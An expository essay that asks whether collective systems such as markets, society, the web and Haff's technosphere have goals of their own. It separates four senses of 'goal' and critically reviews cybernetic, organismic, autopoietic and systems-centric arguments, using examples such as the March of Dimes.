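# Do collective systems such as society and the web have goals of their own? Systems-centric and human-centric views of the future

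## What it means for a system to have a goal

A collective system is a lasting pattern of interaction among many people and machines, such as a firm, a market, a society or the World Wide Web. Some writers hold that such systems maintain and enlarge themselves regardless of what their members want, and that they will be the main actors of the future. Others expect people to be the main actors, and think the great change ahead will be copying human minds onto computers. They disagree partly about facts concerning society and technology, and partly because people use the word "goal" in at least four senses.

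A system can have a goal in one sense but not in another, as the history of an American charity shows. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and put his former law partner, Basil O'Connor, in charge. O'Connor built up 3,100 county chapters, which collected small gifts from tens of millions of Americans, and the foundation paid for Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. On 12 April 1955, according to *The March of Dimes Foundation*, a short history from Arizona State University, epidemiologists announced that the vaccine worked. The foundation had done most of what Roosevelt set it up to do, but it did not close. On 22 July 1958 O'Connor told the press that it would expand to other conditions, including birth defects. As the March of Dimes, it still works on the health of mothers and babies.

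*Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) names the people who chose the foundation's new goal. In 1951 O'Connor told Melvin Glasser, a colleague from the Red Cross, that he was like the head of General Motors with a car about to become obsolete, and asked him to take on the problem. Glasser had Gallup survey 2,000 members of the public and had Columbia University researchers interview 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 other people. He then drew up 28 criteria for a new cause. One was that it should be a health problem that threatened people in every region and class, since this would suit an organisation that depended on many small gifts. Old age failed several of the criteria, and O'Connor doubted that it would interest the chapters. He, Glasser and two colleagues settled on arthritis and birth defects at a meeting in the Bahamas in 1956.

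A few men made the choice, for reasons they stated, but the existing chapters, volunteers and fundraising methods had already narrowed their options. O'Connor thought it would be "a criminal disservice to the American people" to disband them. Sociologists call it goal displacement when keeping an organisation going takes the place of its founding purpose. The public was slow to follow. Contributions fell for ten years from their 1954 peak of more than $64 million, many volunteters left, and giving rose again only in 1965, when the foundation was narrowing its work to birth defects. This can be told as the story of an organisation that struggled to stay alive, or as the story of O'Connor and Glasser, without treating the organisation as a character. March of Dimes' *History* says that "we" did the vaccine work and then "shifted focus", though hardly any of the charity's current staff can have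 been there in 1955.

### Four senses of "goal"

A *designer's purpose* is the reason someone made a thing. Roosevelt's purpose, for example, was to beat polio. This kind of purpose belongs to the maker, and it can end while the thing continues.

A *control goal* is a state that a system returns to, through feedback, whenever something disturbs it. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it has a control goal of 20 degrees.

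A *selected function* is an effect that explains why a thing exists or persists, because earlier versions with that effect lasted or left copies. It is easy to confuse with a control goal because the two often coincide. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright where they differ. Freshwater plankton rise and sink over the day, keeping the light around them roughly constant, as an experimenter can show with lamps. Steady light is the control goal, but the behaviour was selected for a different benefit. Wright thought this benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks escape from predators is more likely.

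A *represented aim* is an outcome that an agent pictures or states and acts to bring about. Biologists sometimes describe a behavior as if it had a represented aim when a selected function is enough to explain it. Okasha gives the example of saying that female rats kill their malformed young because they know the young will not survive and do not want to waste resources on them. Selection could produce this behavior whether or not the rats know this.

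Applied to four systems, the senses give different answers, and several of the answers are open to dispute:

| System | Designer's purpose | Control goal | Selected function | Represented aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A comfortable room, for its maker and owner | The temperature on the dial | A weak case: manufacturers kept copying designs that worked | None, on most accounts |
| Ant colony | None | Probably several, such as a steady nest temperature in some species | Yes: colonies that foraged and defended themselves well left more offspring | None that anyone has shown for the colony as a whole |
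| Company | Whatever its founders set it up to do | Some, such as stock levels and cash reserves | Disputed: firms fail and rivals copy the survivors, but only loosely | Its directors have them; whether the company does is disputed |
| The web | Its inventor's: documents that anyone can retrieve by address | None obvious for the whole, though many parts have them | Disputed: some formats and sites spread and others die out | People who work on it have them; whether the web could is disputed |

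The statement that the web has goals may therefore be true in one column's sense of "goal" and false in another's. Someone can also argue from evidence about control goals to a conclusion about represented aims without anyone noticing that the meaning has changed.

### Purpose as steering by feedback

The idea that feedback is enough to give a system a purpose goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. The paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

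Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed to examine only an object's inputs and outputs, not its inner structure. They defined behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object itself is the source of the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. A clock serves its maker's purpose, but it is not itself purposeful because its movement tends towards no final condition. A gun is not purposeful either, since somebody can fire it at random, but a torpedo that seeks its target is. This definition clearly separates the designer's purpose from the control goal.

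Negative feedback steers the torpedo. The gap between its present state and the goal controls what it does next, in the direction that closes the gap. Suppose a system corrects a gap *e* by a proportion *k* at each step, so that the next gap is (1 − *k*)*e*. With *k* = 0.5, a room that is 4 degrees too cold will be 2 degrees too cold after one step and 1 degree too cold after two. With *k* = 2.5, each correction overshoots, and the same room goes from 4 degrees too cold to 6 too warm and then to 9 too cold. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw similar swings in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. The patient's hand oscillates more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. The researchers suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control this kind of feedback.

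The proposal appealed to scientists who distrusted talk of purpose, which had seemed to imply that a future state acts on the present. In a feedback system, the gap between the current state and the goal causes the correction, so no future state has to act as a cause.

Positive feedback adds to a signal without correcting anything, as when an amplifier returns part of its output as input. A network that gains users because it already has many grows this way. Its growth is not yet a goal in the 1943 sense, because there is no target size whose distance from the actual size controls what happens next.

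Critics soon attacked the definitions. The paper that proposed them had already conceded that "may be interpreted" was vague. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, added that by its definition of behaviour, even an object at rest shows behaviour if the things around it move. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some exasperation, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, that Taylor objected to nearly everything in their paper.

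The lasting objection is that the test counts too many things as having goals. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Bedau raises it against later versions of the theory, in which a system has a goal if it reaches the same state from many starting points and returns to that state after a disturbance. Kidneys and muscles together meet both conditions when they keep the water content of a mammal's blood near 90 per cent. A marble in a bowl also meets them, since it rolls back to the bottom from wherever one pushes it, but nobody thinks the marble has a goal.

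Ernest Nagel, who defended the approach, tried to exclude the marble by adding a condition about independent variables, and Bedau tests several readings of it. If at least two independent variables must govern the system, a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature still qualifies. If there must be two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. If the two forces must also be coordinated, the kidneys and muscles no longer qualify, because each responds only to the blood and not to the other. Nagel's later version required the system's own structure to bring about the balance between disturbance and correction, but the marble's return also depends on the structure of the bowl. Bedau concludes that a purely descriptive test cannot work because it leaves out value.

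The 1943 paper is a little less open to counterexamples than its successors because it counts only active behaviour as purposeful. This excludes a marble that rolls back after a push, since the push supplied its energy. It doesn't exclude a candle flame, which burns its own fuel and recovers its shape after a draught. The criterion also doesn't help with collective systems, because people supply energy at every point in them. When a price returns to its old level after a bad harvest, observers can still disagree about whether it is being regulated, as blood is, or settling like a marble in a bowl.

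A second difficulty is that behaviour alone doesn't distinguish a goal from a malfunction. If a thermostat's sensor reads 8 degrees too high, the device will hold a room at 12 degrees when the dial is set to 20. An observer who goes only by its behaviour has to call 12 degrees the goal. Recognising the fault requires some knowledge of the maker's purpose, the device's history or its inner workings. For living things, the biologist Ernst Mayr relied on history and inner workings. As Okasha explains, Mayr held that an evolved program makes a process goal-directed and that feedback only makes it more precise. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance offers another way to decide whether a system has a goal, based on whether treating it as having beliefs and desires helps to predict its behaviour.

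### Emergence, and what "the web" refers to

Claims about collective systems often rest on the idea of emergence, which is that a whole can behave in ways one would not expect from its parts. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives a modest version of this idea for systems made of small parts that change from moment to moment according to a rule. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step.

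Bedau's main example is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. These rules produce the glider, a pattern of five living cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws off gliders and debris in all directions, and as far as Bedau knew, the only way to learn whether it would grow for ever was to run it.

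Strong emergence is the much bolder claim that the whole has causal powers over its parts that do not come from the parts. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and of little use to science. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, some critics of his own version, such as Wilson (2013), object that it describes only the limits of what people can work out, not the world. Bedau holds that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps.

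Weak emergence is enough to make a collective pattern real and hard to foresee, but it does not give the pattern a goal. A glider in Conway's Game of Life travels steadily across the grid, but no feedback keeps it on course, and a collision can destroy it.

It also matters which collective system a writer means, and writers often confuse the internet with the web. The internet is a network of machines that exchange data by a shared set of protocols. The web is a body of linked documents and services that people reach through the internet, and MDN's *World Wide Web* describes it as one of many applications built on the internet. Email is another. W3C, the consortium that writes the web's standards, calls the web an "information space" on its *Help* page, which still leaves some room for interpretation. *What Does W3 Define?* (Berners-Lee and Cailliau, 1994) lists five things that the name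 had come to cover: the idea of a boundless world of information, the system of addresses, the protocol, the markup language and the body of data.

The web's machines, its documents and the society that uses them are different things, and a claim about one may not hold for another. Tim Berners-Lee (2007), who invented the web, points out in *Levels of Abstraction* that a link keeps working only if the organisation that runs the server maintains it, and that some organisations do this better than others. Some of the web's apparent persistence therefore comes from these organisations. W3C describes its main activity as work to ensure the web's long-term growth. This is a represented aim, stated by an organisation with staff and a budget. To say that the web itself seeks to grow is a further claim.

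### Three claims and four positions

Discussions of collective systems often conflate three claims. The first is that such systems have effects nobody intended. Hardly anyone denies this. Drivers who brake a little too hard, for example, can produce a traffic jam that none of them wanted. The second is that the systems have goals. This does not follow from the first, since a jam can form and spread without correcting itself towards any state. The third is that these goals deserve weight, so that frustrating them would be wrong or at least bad. This does not follow from the second. A target-seeking torpedo has a goal in the 1943 sense, but few people would think that moving the ship wrongs the torpedo.

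Four positions differ on the second and third claims. "Systems-centric" and "human-centric" are convenient labels for the first two positions, whose defenders do not form rival schools.

- On the systems-centric view, collective systems are the main actors of the future and act for their own survival and growth.
- On the human-centric view, persons are the main actors and the ones whose continuation matters, and in the version that looks furthest ahead they continue by uploading, which means running a person's mind on a computer by copying the structure and working of the brain.
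- Defenders of group agents hold that an organised group, such as a company with a board and procedures for reaching decisions, can form judgements and aims as a body and act on them, though a mere crowd or market cannot.
- Individualists hold that only individual people have purposes, and that talk of what a society or a firm wants is shorthand for what people in it want and do.

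## Society as an organism that maintains itself

People compared societies to living bodies long before anyone spoke of feedback. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer worked out the comparison in detail in *The Social Organism* (1860). He wanted to show that societies grow without anyone making them. No ruler had told millions of people in Lancashire to make cotton cloth, or people in Staffordshire to make pottery. Each person had looked after his own welfare, and the division of labour had spread so slowly that hardly anyone noticed. Spencer thought that if it suddenly stopped, great numbers of people would die within a week.

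He found four similarities between societies and organisms. Both start small and grow, become more complex, develop parts that depend on one another, and outlive those parts. He also listed four differences and tried to minimize them. Societies have no fixed outward shape, but neither do many plants. Their members live scattered over the land, but some simple algae also consist of separate cells, embedded in jelly. People move about, but farms and factories mostly stay in place as workers come and go. He mostly accepted the fourth difference, that every member of a society can feel while the society as a whole cannot, and he concluded that the state exists for its citizens.

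Spencer then compared the parts of a society to those of an animal. Goods correspond to blood, and roads and railways to blood vessels. Profit corresponds to the surplus of nutrition over waste that an organ needs to grow. Telegraph wires ran beside railways as nerves run beside arteries, and one wire in each group regulated the trains, much as a nerve adjusts the width of an artery. Parliament corresponds to the brain because both average out competing interests. Spencer warned readers against using the human body as the model, and thought a much lower vertebrate would be closer.

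Parallels of this kind are too easy to find. Spencer himself complained that Plato's and Hobbes's comparisons cancelled each other out. His friend Thomas Henry Huxley studied the same invertebrates and saw bodies ruled by a brain, where Spencer saw something more like a republic. The four likenesses also don't show that society has goals, since a language grows, becomes more complex and outlives its speakers too.

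Spencer came closest to describing society as having a control goal when he wrote about Oliver Cromwell, who ruled England in the 1650s. Institutions that Cromwell had suppressed revived soon after his death, which looks like a system returning to its earlier state after a disturbance. But Spencer attributed this to the character of the English, who he thought went back to their old institutions because those institutions suited them.

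### A society that makes its own parts

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, tried in *The Global Superorganism* (2007) to replace the list of similarities between societies and organisms with a mechanism. He accepts that most sociologists had abandoned the comparison, partly because it suggested a rigid hierarchy and partly because it reminded them of Hitler's and Stalin's states. His superorganism, an organism-like whole made up of organisms, has no commanding brain. He thinks human society is closer to a sponge, whose cells can survive alone, than to an ant colony.

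Despite the paper's title, Heylighen is less concerned with whether society strictly is a superorganism than with how useful it is to model society "as if it were an organism". He calls this the "collective stance", a phrase he takes from Gaines (1994). Much like Dennett's intentional stance, it is justified by how well it helps explain events. But Heylighen also makes the stronger claim that societies and organisms both belong to a wider class of living systems. The model could be useful even if this were false, just as engineers can usefully model traffic as a fluid although it is not one.

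The stronger claim depends on autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the idea to define life. The standard example is the cell, whose chemical reactions make the molecules that keep those reactions going.

Heylighen first argues that self-production matters more than reproduction. Certain crystals and computer viruses can multiply without being alive, while a childless aunt is alive. Societies can therefore be organisms even though they rarely have offspring, and he suggests that Britain's former colonies might count as offspring. He takes the physical components of society to be people and their artefacts. People produce more people with the help of houses, tools and books, and artefacts produce more artefacts with the help of people.

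An autopoietic system must also be closed in its organisation. It can take in energy and raw materials and give off waste, but each of its components must come from other components of the same system. Countries, firms and families do not meet this condition, since they bring in people, goods or knowledge from outside. Heylighen concludes that only global society as a whole meets it. This is awkward for the systems-centric view, because by his test neither a company nor the web is an organism, and the web is at most part of an organism's nervous system.

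Heylighen also admits that closure is rarely complete. Animals cannot live on air, water and minerals, so they have to eat molecules made by other organisms. Global society likewise depends on trees and on fossil fuels, which plants produced millions of years ago. He responds that autopoiesis comes in degrees. This undercuts his reason for singling out global society, because a large country that makes most of what it uses would then also be autopoietic to a considerable degree. If closure had to be complete, global society would not be autopoietic either, because it depends on coal and oil.

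Global society may also not be merging into a single whole. Heylighen predicted a worldwide consensus on values and standards, partly because he considered the basic values beneath different political systems effectively universal. David Ronfeldt (2025), in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, replies that global communication has had no such homogenising effect. He points to China's growing power and to sharper disagreement about which values are universal, and he now thinks it more likely that separate, competing superorganisms will last far into the future. If he is right, the model that Heylighen recommended for its usefulness made a wrong prediction. Rival blocs that still trade with one another would not be closed either, so by Heylighen's test none of them would fully qualify as an organism.

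### The missing membrane

Heylighen reports that Maturana and Varela would restrict their idea of autopoiesis to biological organisms, and that their original definition requires a system to produce its own boundary in space. Most societies have nothing like the membrane that a cell makes.

Varela also objected to applying the word "production" to social systems, because molecules in a cell literally make other molecules, whereas the members of an institution mostly instruct, pay and persuade one another. He preferred to call such systems autonomous, a broader term that does not require them to make their own parts. In *The Tree of Knowledge*, Maturana and Varela also argued, much as Spencer had, that the cells of an organism exist for the organism, while a human society exists for its members.

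Heylighen replies first that the Earth already supplies society's boundary, since the atmosphere keeps out cosmic rays and meteorites and the solid rock keeps out the heat from below. He compares this to a hermit crab, which still counts as an organism even though it did not make its shell. His second reply is that a boundary need not be physical. An immune system separates what belongs from what doesn't by recognising and expelling whatever breaks the system's rules, and in society the police, the courts and the army do this.

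The hermit crab comparison doesn't help much, because the crab grows its own skin under the borrowed shell. The two replies also imply different boundaries for society. Heylighen lists wild animals among the invaders that society's immune system keeps out, although they live inside the atmosphere, and he counts satellites among society's sense organs, although they orbit far above most of it.

### Luhmann's society without people

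The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided the problem in *Social Systems* (1984) by arguing that society consists of communications and that human beings belong to its environment.

A communication in Luhmann's sense has three parts: some information, the act of conveying it, and somebody's understanding that it has been conveyed. For example, a shop quotes a price, a customer places an order, the shop sends an invoice, and the customer pays. Each step makes sense only because of the earlier ones, and each makes the next possible. Luhmann concluded that communications produce further communications, so that society makes its own elements, as a cell does. Society needs no membrane in his account, because all communications lie inside it and everything else lies outside. Like Heylighen, he thought there was now only one society, which covered the world.

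Luhmann thought that society needs people, because communication stops without minds and bodies to take part in it. But he held that a thought becomes part of society only when someone communicates it, and that the speaker cannot then control what others make of it. A careless remark, for example, can turn into a public quarrel.

The obvious objection is that an invoice does not produce a payment, since a clerk has to read it and decide to pay. A follower of Luhmann can answer that the clerk supplies the capacity to respond, while earlier communications determine which responses count as paying. This reasonably describes how a practice constrains the people in it, but it does not show that communications produce one another without anyone's help.

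Even if Luhmann was right about what society consists of, that would not show that society has a control goal. In his account, society continues as long as one communication leads to another, whatever they are about, so a bitter lawsuit sustains it as well as a friendly correspondence does. Society does not have to return to a particular state after a disturbance, and nothing has to measure how far it is from that state. Heylighen's argument requires both self-production and steering by feedback, which are separate properties.

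### Metabolism, nerves and the control loop

Heylighen uses a list of functions from the systems theorist James Grier Miller to show how society maintains itself. Some deal with matter and energy. Mines and wells take materials in, refineries convert them, pipelines and ships distribute them, factories make products, warehouses store them as fat stores energy in the body, and sewers and chimneys remove waste. Other functions deal with information. Reporters and scientists act as senses, experts and politicians interpret what they find, and libraries serve as memory. Governments, markets and voters make decisions, and executives carry them out.

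This improves on Spencer, because Heylighen matches functions without expecting a separate organ for each. Many bodies and machines can share one function, as the cells of the immune system do. But any large economy will have something that matches every item on the list, so we cannot use the list alone to distinguish an organism from a busy collection of people.

The information functions matter more to Heylighen's case because they are supposed to keep society stable. For this he relies on William Powers, whose theory explains behaviour as an organism's continuing attempt to bring what it perceives close to a preferred state, called the reference level. The organism acts, senses the remaining deviation, and acts again.

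A simple version of the loop takes three lines of algebra. Let *r* be the reference level, *p* the perceived state and *d* a disturbance from outside. The system's output is *G*(*r* − *p*), where *G* is the gain, or how strongly the system reacts to each unit of error. The perceived state is the output plus the disturbance:

*p* = *G*(*r* − *p*) + *d*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* = (*Gr* + *d*)/(1 + *G*)

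Suppose the reference level is 100 and the disturbance is −20.

| Gain *G* | Perceived state *p* | Remaining error *r* − *p* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 9 | 88 | 12 | 108 |
| 99 | 98.8 | 1.2 | 118.8 |

At a gain of 1, the disturbance lowers the result by 10, from the 50 that the loop would otherwise reach. At a gain of 99, it lowers the result by only 0.2. This is what Heylighen means when he writes that effective control needs amplification. When the response is weak, the outcome depends as much on the disturbance as on the system, but a strong response makes it depend almost entirely on the reference level. The formula gives only the state in which the loop settles, so it does not show that a strong response can overshoot if it comes too late, as in the room that swung between too warm and too cold.

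### Who sets the reference level?

Heylighen's main social example of such a loop is the market. A shortage raises the price, so producers make more, and the extra supply brings the price down again. Nobody is in charge of the process, which is spread over all the buyers and sellers. He thinks better transport and communications raise the loop's gain, because producers respond sooner and to smaller changes in price. These improvements also speed up self-reinforcing processes such as speculation, in which buying leads to more buying.

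Suppose consumers want 100 tonnes of wheat a day and a drought removes 20. At a gain of 99, growers elsewhere make up nearly all of the loss, and 98.8 tonnes reach the market. The wheat supply system has a control goal that no single person pursues.

Heylighen says the figure of 100 comes from demand, which emerges from "the collective desire of all consumers". We can check whether the goal is independent of people by changing what they want. Suppose many consumers switch to rice, so that total demand for wheat falls to 60 tonnes. If the market had its own goal of 100, something would push consumption back up. In the formula, supply instead settles at 59.2 tonnes. Producers work against the drought because it is a disturbance, but they follow the change in taste because it resets the goal. Similarly, a thermostat counteracts the cold from an open window but adopts a new target temperature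 when someone turns the dial.

Demand, however, differs somewhat from what people want. A hungry person with no money adds nothing to it, and a rich person adds a great deal, so people set the reference level roughly in proportion to what they can spend. Sellers also advertise to raise demand. These are good reasons to deny that markets serve everyone equally, but neither spending nor advertising gives the market a goal apart from people, since people do both for their own purposes.

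The market also differs from the loop in the formula because demand itself depends on the price. If the drought leaves 80 tonnes and nobody can grow more, the price may rise until buyers want only 80. Supply and demand then match again, but the lost supply has not been replaced. A thermostat would close the gap in the same way if it lowered its own target temperature whenever the heating failed. An observer who sees a market return to balance therefore has to check whether supply recovered or demand fell, because only a recovery in supply is regulation of the kind that Heylighen describes.

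Heylighen's larger claim is that goals form a hierarchy, with the survival and reproduction of the organisation at the top. In the market example, however, the higher goals are the survival and quality of life of the consumers. These goals differ because a society could keep its organisation going while its members grew poorer, and its members could choose to live better under another organisation. To support his claim, Heylighen would need a loop that has the continued organisation of society as its reference level and corrects departures from it even when people want them.

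The law is a better candidate than the market for a system with goals of its own. Courts enforce rules that earlier generations made, sometimes against the wishes of most people now living. But legislators can repeal a law, and it works only as long as judges and police officers enforce it. The law can slow people down when they try to change their society, which is a kind of resistance, though it is hard to see in it a goal that no person holds.

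### From the superorganism to the noosphere

Heylighen's later work tries to define a goal in a way that covers both cells and societies. It uses a branch of mathematics called Chemical Organization Theory, which despite its name can describe any process that turns some resources into others. In *Chemical Organization Theory as a General Modeling Framework for Self-Sustaining Systems*, Heylighen, Beigi and Veloz (2024) define an "organization" as a system that is closed, meaning its processes add no new kind of resource, and self-maintaining, meaning they lose none of the existing kinds.

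A village that lives on grain might harvest 100 sacks a year, eat 75 and sow 20, leaving 5 to spare. As long as this continues, the village replaces what it uses. If the harvest falls to 90, the village is 5 sacks short. If the villagers make up the difference by sowing less, the next harvest will be smaller still. The arrangement maintains itself in good years, but nothing in it restores the harvest after a bad one.

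*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022) therefore uses a stricter criterion, interpreting a goal as a "far-from-equilibrium attractor". An attractor is a state or pattern that a system moves towards from a range of starting points, called its basin. A system is far from equilibrium if it needs a steady flow of energy to stay as it is. This rules out the marble in a bowl, which needs no energy to lie at the bottom, but not a candle flame, which needs a constant supply to keep burning.

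Heylighen's research centre in Brussels, the Center Leo Apostel (CLEA), deals with such cases by requiring resilience, meaning that a system must recover from a wide range of disturbances. CLEA's *A Research Story* gives the example of a convection cell, the circular flow that appears in a liquid heated from below. The cell sustains itself, but a small fall in the temperature difference may destroy it, so the group does not count it as effectively goal-directed. The researchers do not yet know how wide the range of disturbances has to be.

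The group has tested these ideas on computer-generated networks by adding or removing resources and reactions and recording whether an organisation survives, collapses or turns into a different one. It found that a collection of organisations that turn into one another can be more resilient than its members. An economy whose firms fail and are replaced by others may be like this. But CLEA says that comparison with data from real social systems is still to come. For now, the case for including societies is that the mathematics is general enough to describe them.

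The definition also allows a system to survive by becoming a new organisation with a new structure. By that standard, the polio foundation survived when it took up birth defects, which seems right. But a researcher then needs a way to tell survival from replacement, since otherwise almost any sequence of changes could count as one system keeping itself alive.

The group is sometimes too quick to attribute agency to systems that maintain themselves. *Relational Agency*, CLEA's announcement of a seminar by Heylighen, says that a self-maintaining organisation "defines a higher-level agency". If self-maintenance is agency by definition, then a society that maintains itself is an agent, but only in that sense. Showing that the society has a represented aim would still take separate evidence.

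In his recent writing, Heylighen calls the planetary system the noosphere, a term associated with the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. His colleague Clément Vidal (2021), in *What is the Noosphere?*, distinguishes two meanings of the word: the planetary superorganism, and the sum of the information that humans and machines process. Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal (2024), in *The Third Story of the Universe*, use the first meaning, which they take to include humanity, its technology and the ecosystem. Their definition no longer contains the "as if" of 2007.

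They also write that all living systems are goal-directed, and give the example of bacteria that swim towards food and away from poison. An experimenter can test this by moving the food and seeing whether the bacteria follow it. Nobody has yet described a comparable test for the noosphere. In *Relational Agency and the New Paradigm for Prosocial Organization*, Heylighen (2026) argues that cooperation can arise from interactions that reinforce one another, without altruism or central control. Spencer had said much the same about the cotton trade. This explains how people come to act together, but it doesn't show that the society they form acts on its own behalf. In *The Third Story*, Heylighen and colleagues invite individuals to work towards the further integration of the noosphere. Its growth then becomes a represented goal, held by the people who accept the invitation.

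## Technology and the web as systems that people serve

Heylighen counts machines among the components of society. Other writers start from technology instead, and treat people as components that keep it running. The English writer Samuel Butler suggested this half in jest in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in 1863. He wrote that machines were improving much faster than animals ever had, and that more people every day spent their lives tending machines. He expected people to end up like horses and dogs, comfortable but not in charge. One objection is that machines can't reproduce without us. Butler answered in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) that red clover can't reproduce without bumblebees either, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system.

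Later writers mostly dropped the comparison with animals. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that efficiency had come to determine people's choices. Once someone finds the most efficient way to farm or fight, those who stick to another way lose to those who adopt it. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, described "reverse adaptation" in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. For example, an organisation with great technical capacity may look for a mission to match, much as the polio foundation did.

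None of this requires technology to have goals, since Ellul's farmers are competing with one another and Winner's managers want to keep their organisations in work. Peter Haff, a physicist and geologist at Duke University, makes a bolder claim.

### People as parts of the technosphere

In *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (2014), Haff describes the "technosphere", the worldwide system of technology together with the people and institutions that run it. It contains power grids, banks, governments, farms, office memos and nearly everyone alive. Haff calls people "essential but, nonetheless, subordinate parts" of this system. He says this view moves the discussion of environmental damage "from a human-centric to a system-centric perspective".

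He uses population figures to estimate how much people depend on the technosphere. Perhaps 10 million people lived on Earth before there was much technology, and the total is now approaching 10 billion. He infers that about 999 in every 1,000 people owe their existence to technological systems.

Haff's six rules start from differences in size. Some things are much smaller than a person, such as blood cells and transistors. Others are of similar size, such as other people, cars and phones, and others are much larger, such as cities and the technosphere. He thinks a few constraints follow from these differences for any large organised system, whatever it is made of.

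| Rule | What it says | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccessibility | A large system cannot act directly on one of its much smaller parts | A hand that reaches for one cell of a fallen leaf picks up the whole leaf |
| Impotence | Most small parts cannot noticeably change the large system | One person's complaint rarely changes a bureaucracy's policy |
| Control | Nobody can control a system that has more kinds of behaviour than they have themselves | A captain can command a warship only because its designers simplified the controls |
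| Reciprocity | Things interact directly only with things of roughly their own size | People deal with salesmen, phones and bills, not with the technosphere |
| Performance | Most parts must do some work that supports the system | People hold jobs, pay taxes and have children |
| Provision | The system must give its parts conditions in which they can do that work | A railway keeps its tracks smooth, and the technosphere supplies food and medicine |

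The rule of impotence has exceptions. In 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into a tree, and the failure spread until 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost electricity. Haff argues that such cascades must be rare, because a system that reacted strongly to every small part would soon stop working.

Haff takes the rule of control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. If *N* kinds of disturbance can upset a system, and a controller has *M* effective responses, then full control requires *M* to be at least *N*. For example, if a ship faces six kinds of trouble, each with its own remedy, a captain who knows only four of the remedies can't deal with the other two. Nobody designed the technosphere with controls for steering it, so Haff concludes that nobody can command it.

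This rule is convincing, but it covers only full control by one controller. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and they didn't have to manage the rest of the world's industry to do it. A government or a scientific body can also respond in more ways than any one of its members.

### From persistence to purpose

Under the rules of impotence and control, most people cannot steer the whole system. Haff makes a separate argument, based on survival, that the system steers itself. He argues that a system that has outlasted many generations of its parts, such as buildings and governments, must be organised to find and use energy reliably. Otherwise it would have run down and "would not be available for us to discuss".

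Haff moves from these requirements to the technosphere's "demands", and then to "interests" that people must consider alongside their own. He describes leaders as a mechanism that the system uses to survive. *Technosphere* (Haff, 2023) turns this conclusion into a "Rule of Agency", under which every system has the intrinsic purpose of ensuring its own survival. Haff adds that this purpose doesn't imply consciousness or intention.

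The step from "hard to control" to "has a goal" fails here, because a system that has lasted must have had energy but need not have done anything to secure it. A river replaces its water within weeks or months and can last for thousands of years because rain keeps falling, though nothing in the river works to keep it falling. The technosphere has also not lasted very long by Haff's own measure. If industrial technology is 250 years old and a building stands for 80 years, the technosphere has lasted about three building lifetimes. A poorly organised system could last that long with enough coal and oil.

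Haff's account of growth also counts against the idea that the technosphere has a goal of survival. He thinks the technosphere uses more and more energy and that no system can do so indefinitely. Side effects such as new pathogens and climate change would eventually spread faster than people could adapt, and the system would lose its coherence. A system with survival as its control goal would slow down as that danger grew. In 2014 Haff wrote that the stresses of climate change might lead to a first step towards self-limiting, "thermostatic" behaviour, which suggests that the technosphere doesn't yet limit itself. He explains its growth without assuming a purpose. When energy is plentiful, there are more ways to increase its use than to hold it steady.

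A better argument would start from resistance. Haff says that the technosphere tends to resist attempts to compromise its function. Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere* takes up his point that when part of a power grid fails, many people and automatic equipment immediately work to restore it. Restoring the grid is a real control goal, but customers set it, as they do in the wheat market. When people stopped wanting telegrams, nothing restored the demand, and Western Union delivered its last one in 2006.

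Haff could answer that the technosphere merely shed a part, as a tree sheds leaves. He would then need a case in which people wanted less of the technosphere as a whole and it stopped them. His best candidate is people's dependence on it for food, water and medicine, which keeps nearly everyone from leaving. This explains why people would repair a system they disliked, but they would do so to stay alive, which is their own aim. The protection also lasts only as long as the system needs their work.

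Some of the theory is hard to test because its definitions assume its conclusions. In *What is a part?*, a chapter of his Duke blog, Haff counts something as a part only if it cooperates with other parts to sustain their host system, so a system's parts can hardly fail to support it. His treatment of leaders has a similar problem. He holds that a successful chief executive serves the system's needs, while Nelson Mandela and Mahatma Gandhi, who opposed the way their societies worked, were malfunctioning parts from the system's point of view. If every leader either serves the system or is malfunctioning, nothing a leader does can count against the theory.

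Earth-system researchers have objected mainly to how little room Haff leaves for human choice. Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017), in *The Technosphere in Earth system analysis*, argue that his view conflicts with the thinking behind the United Nations' sustainable development goals, which assume that people can choose a different path. They would replace his fixed layers with networks in which people shape technology and technology shapes what people want, without either fully controlling the other. Their models would also include culture, society and the natural environment, because all of these evolve together.

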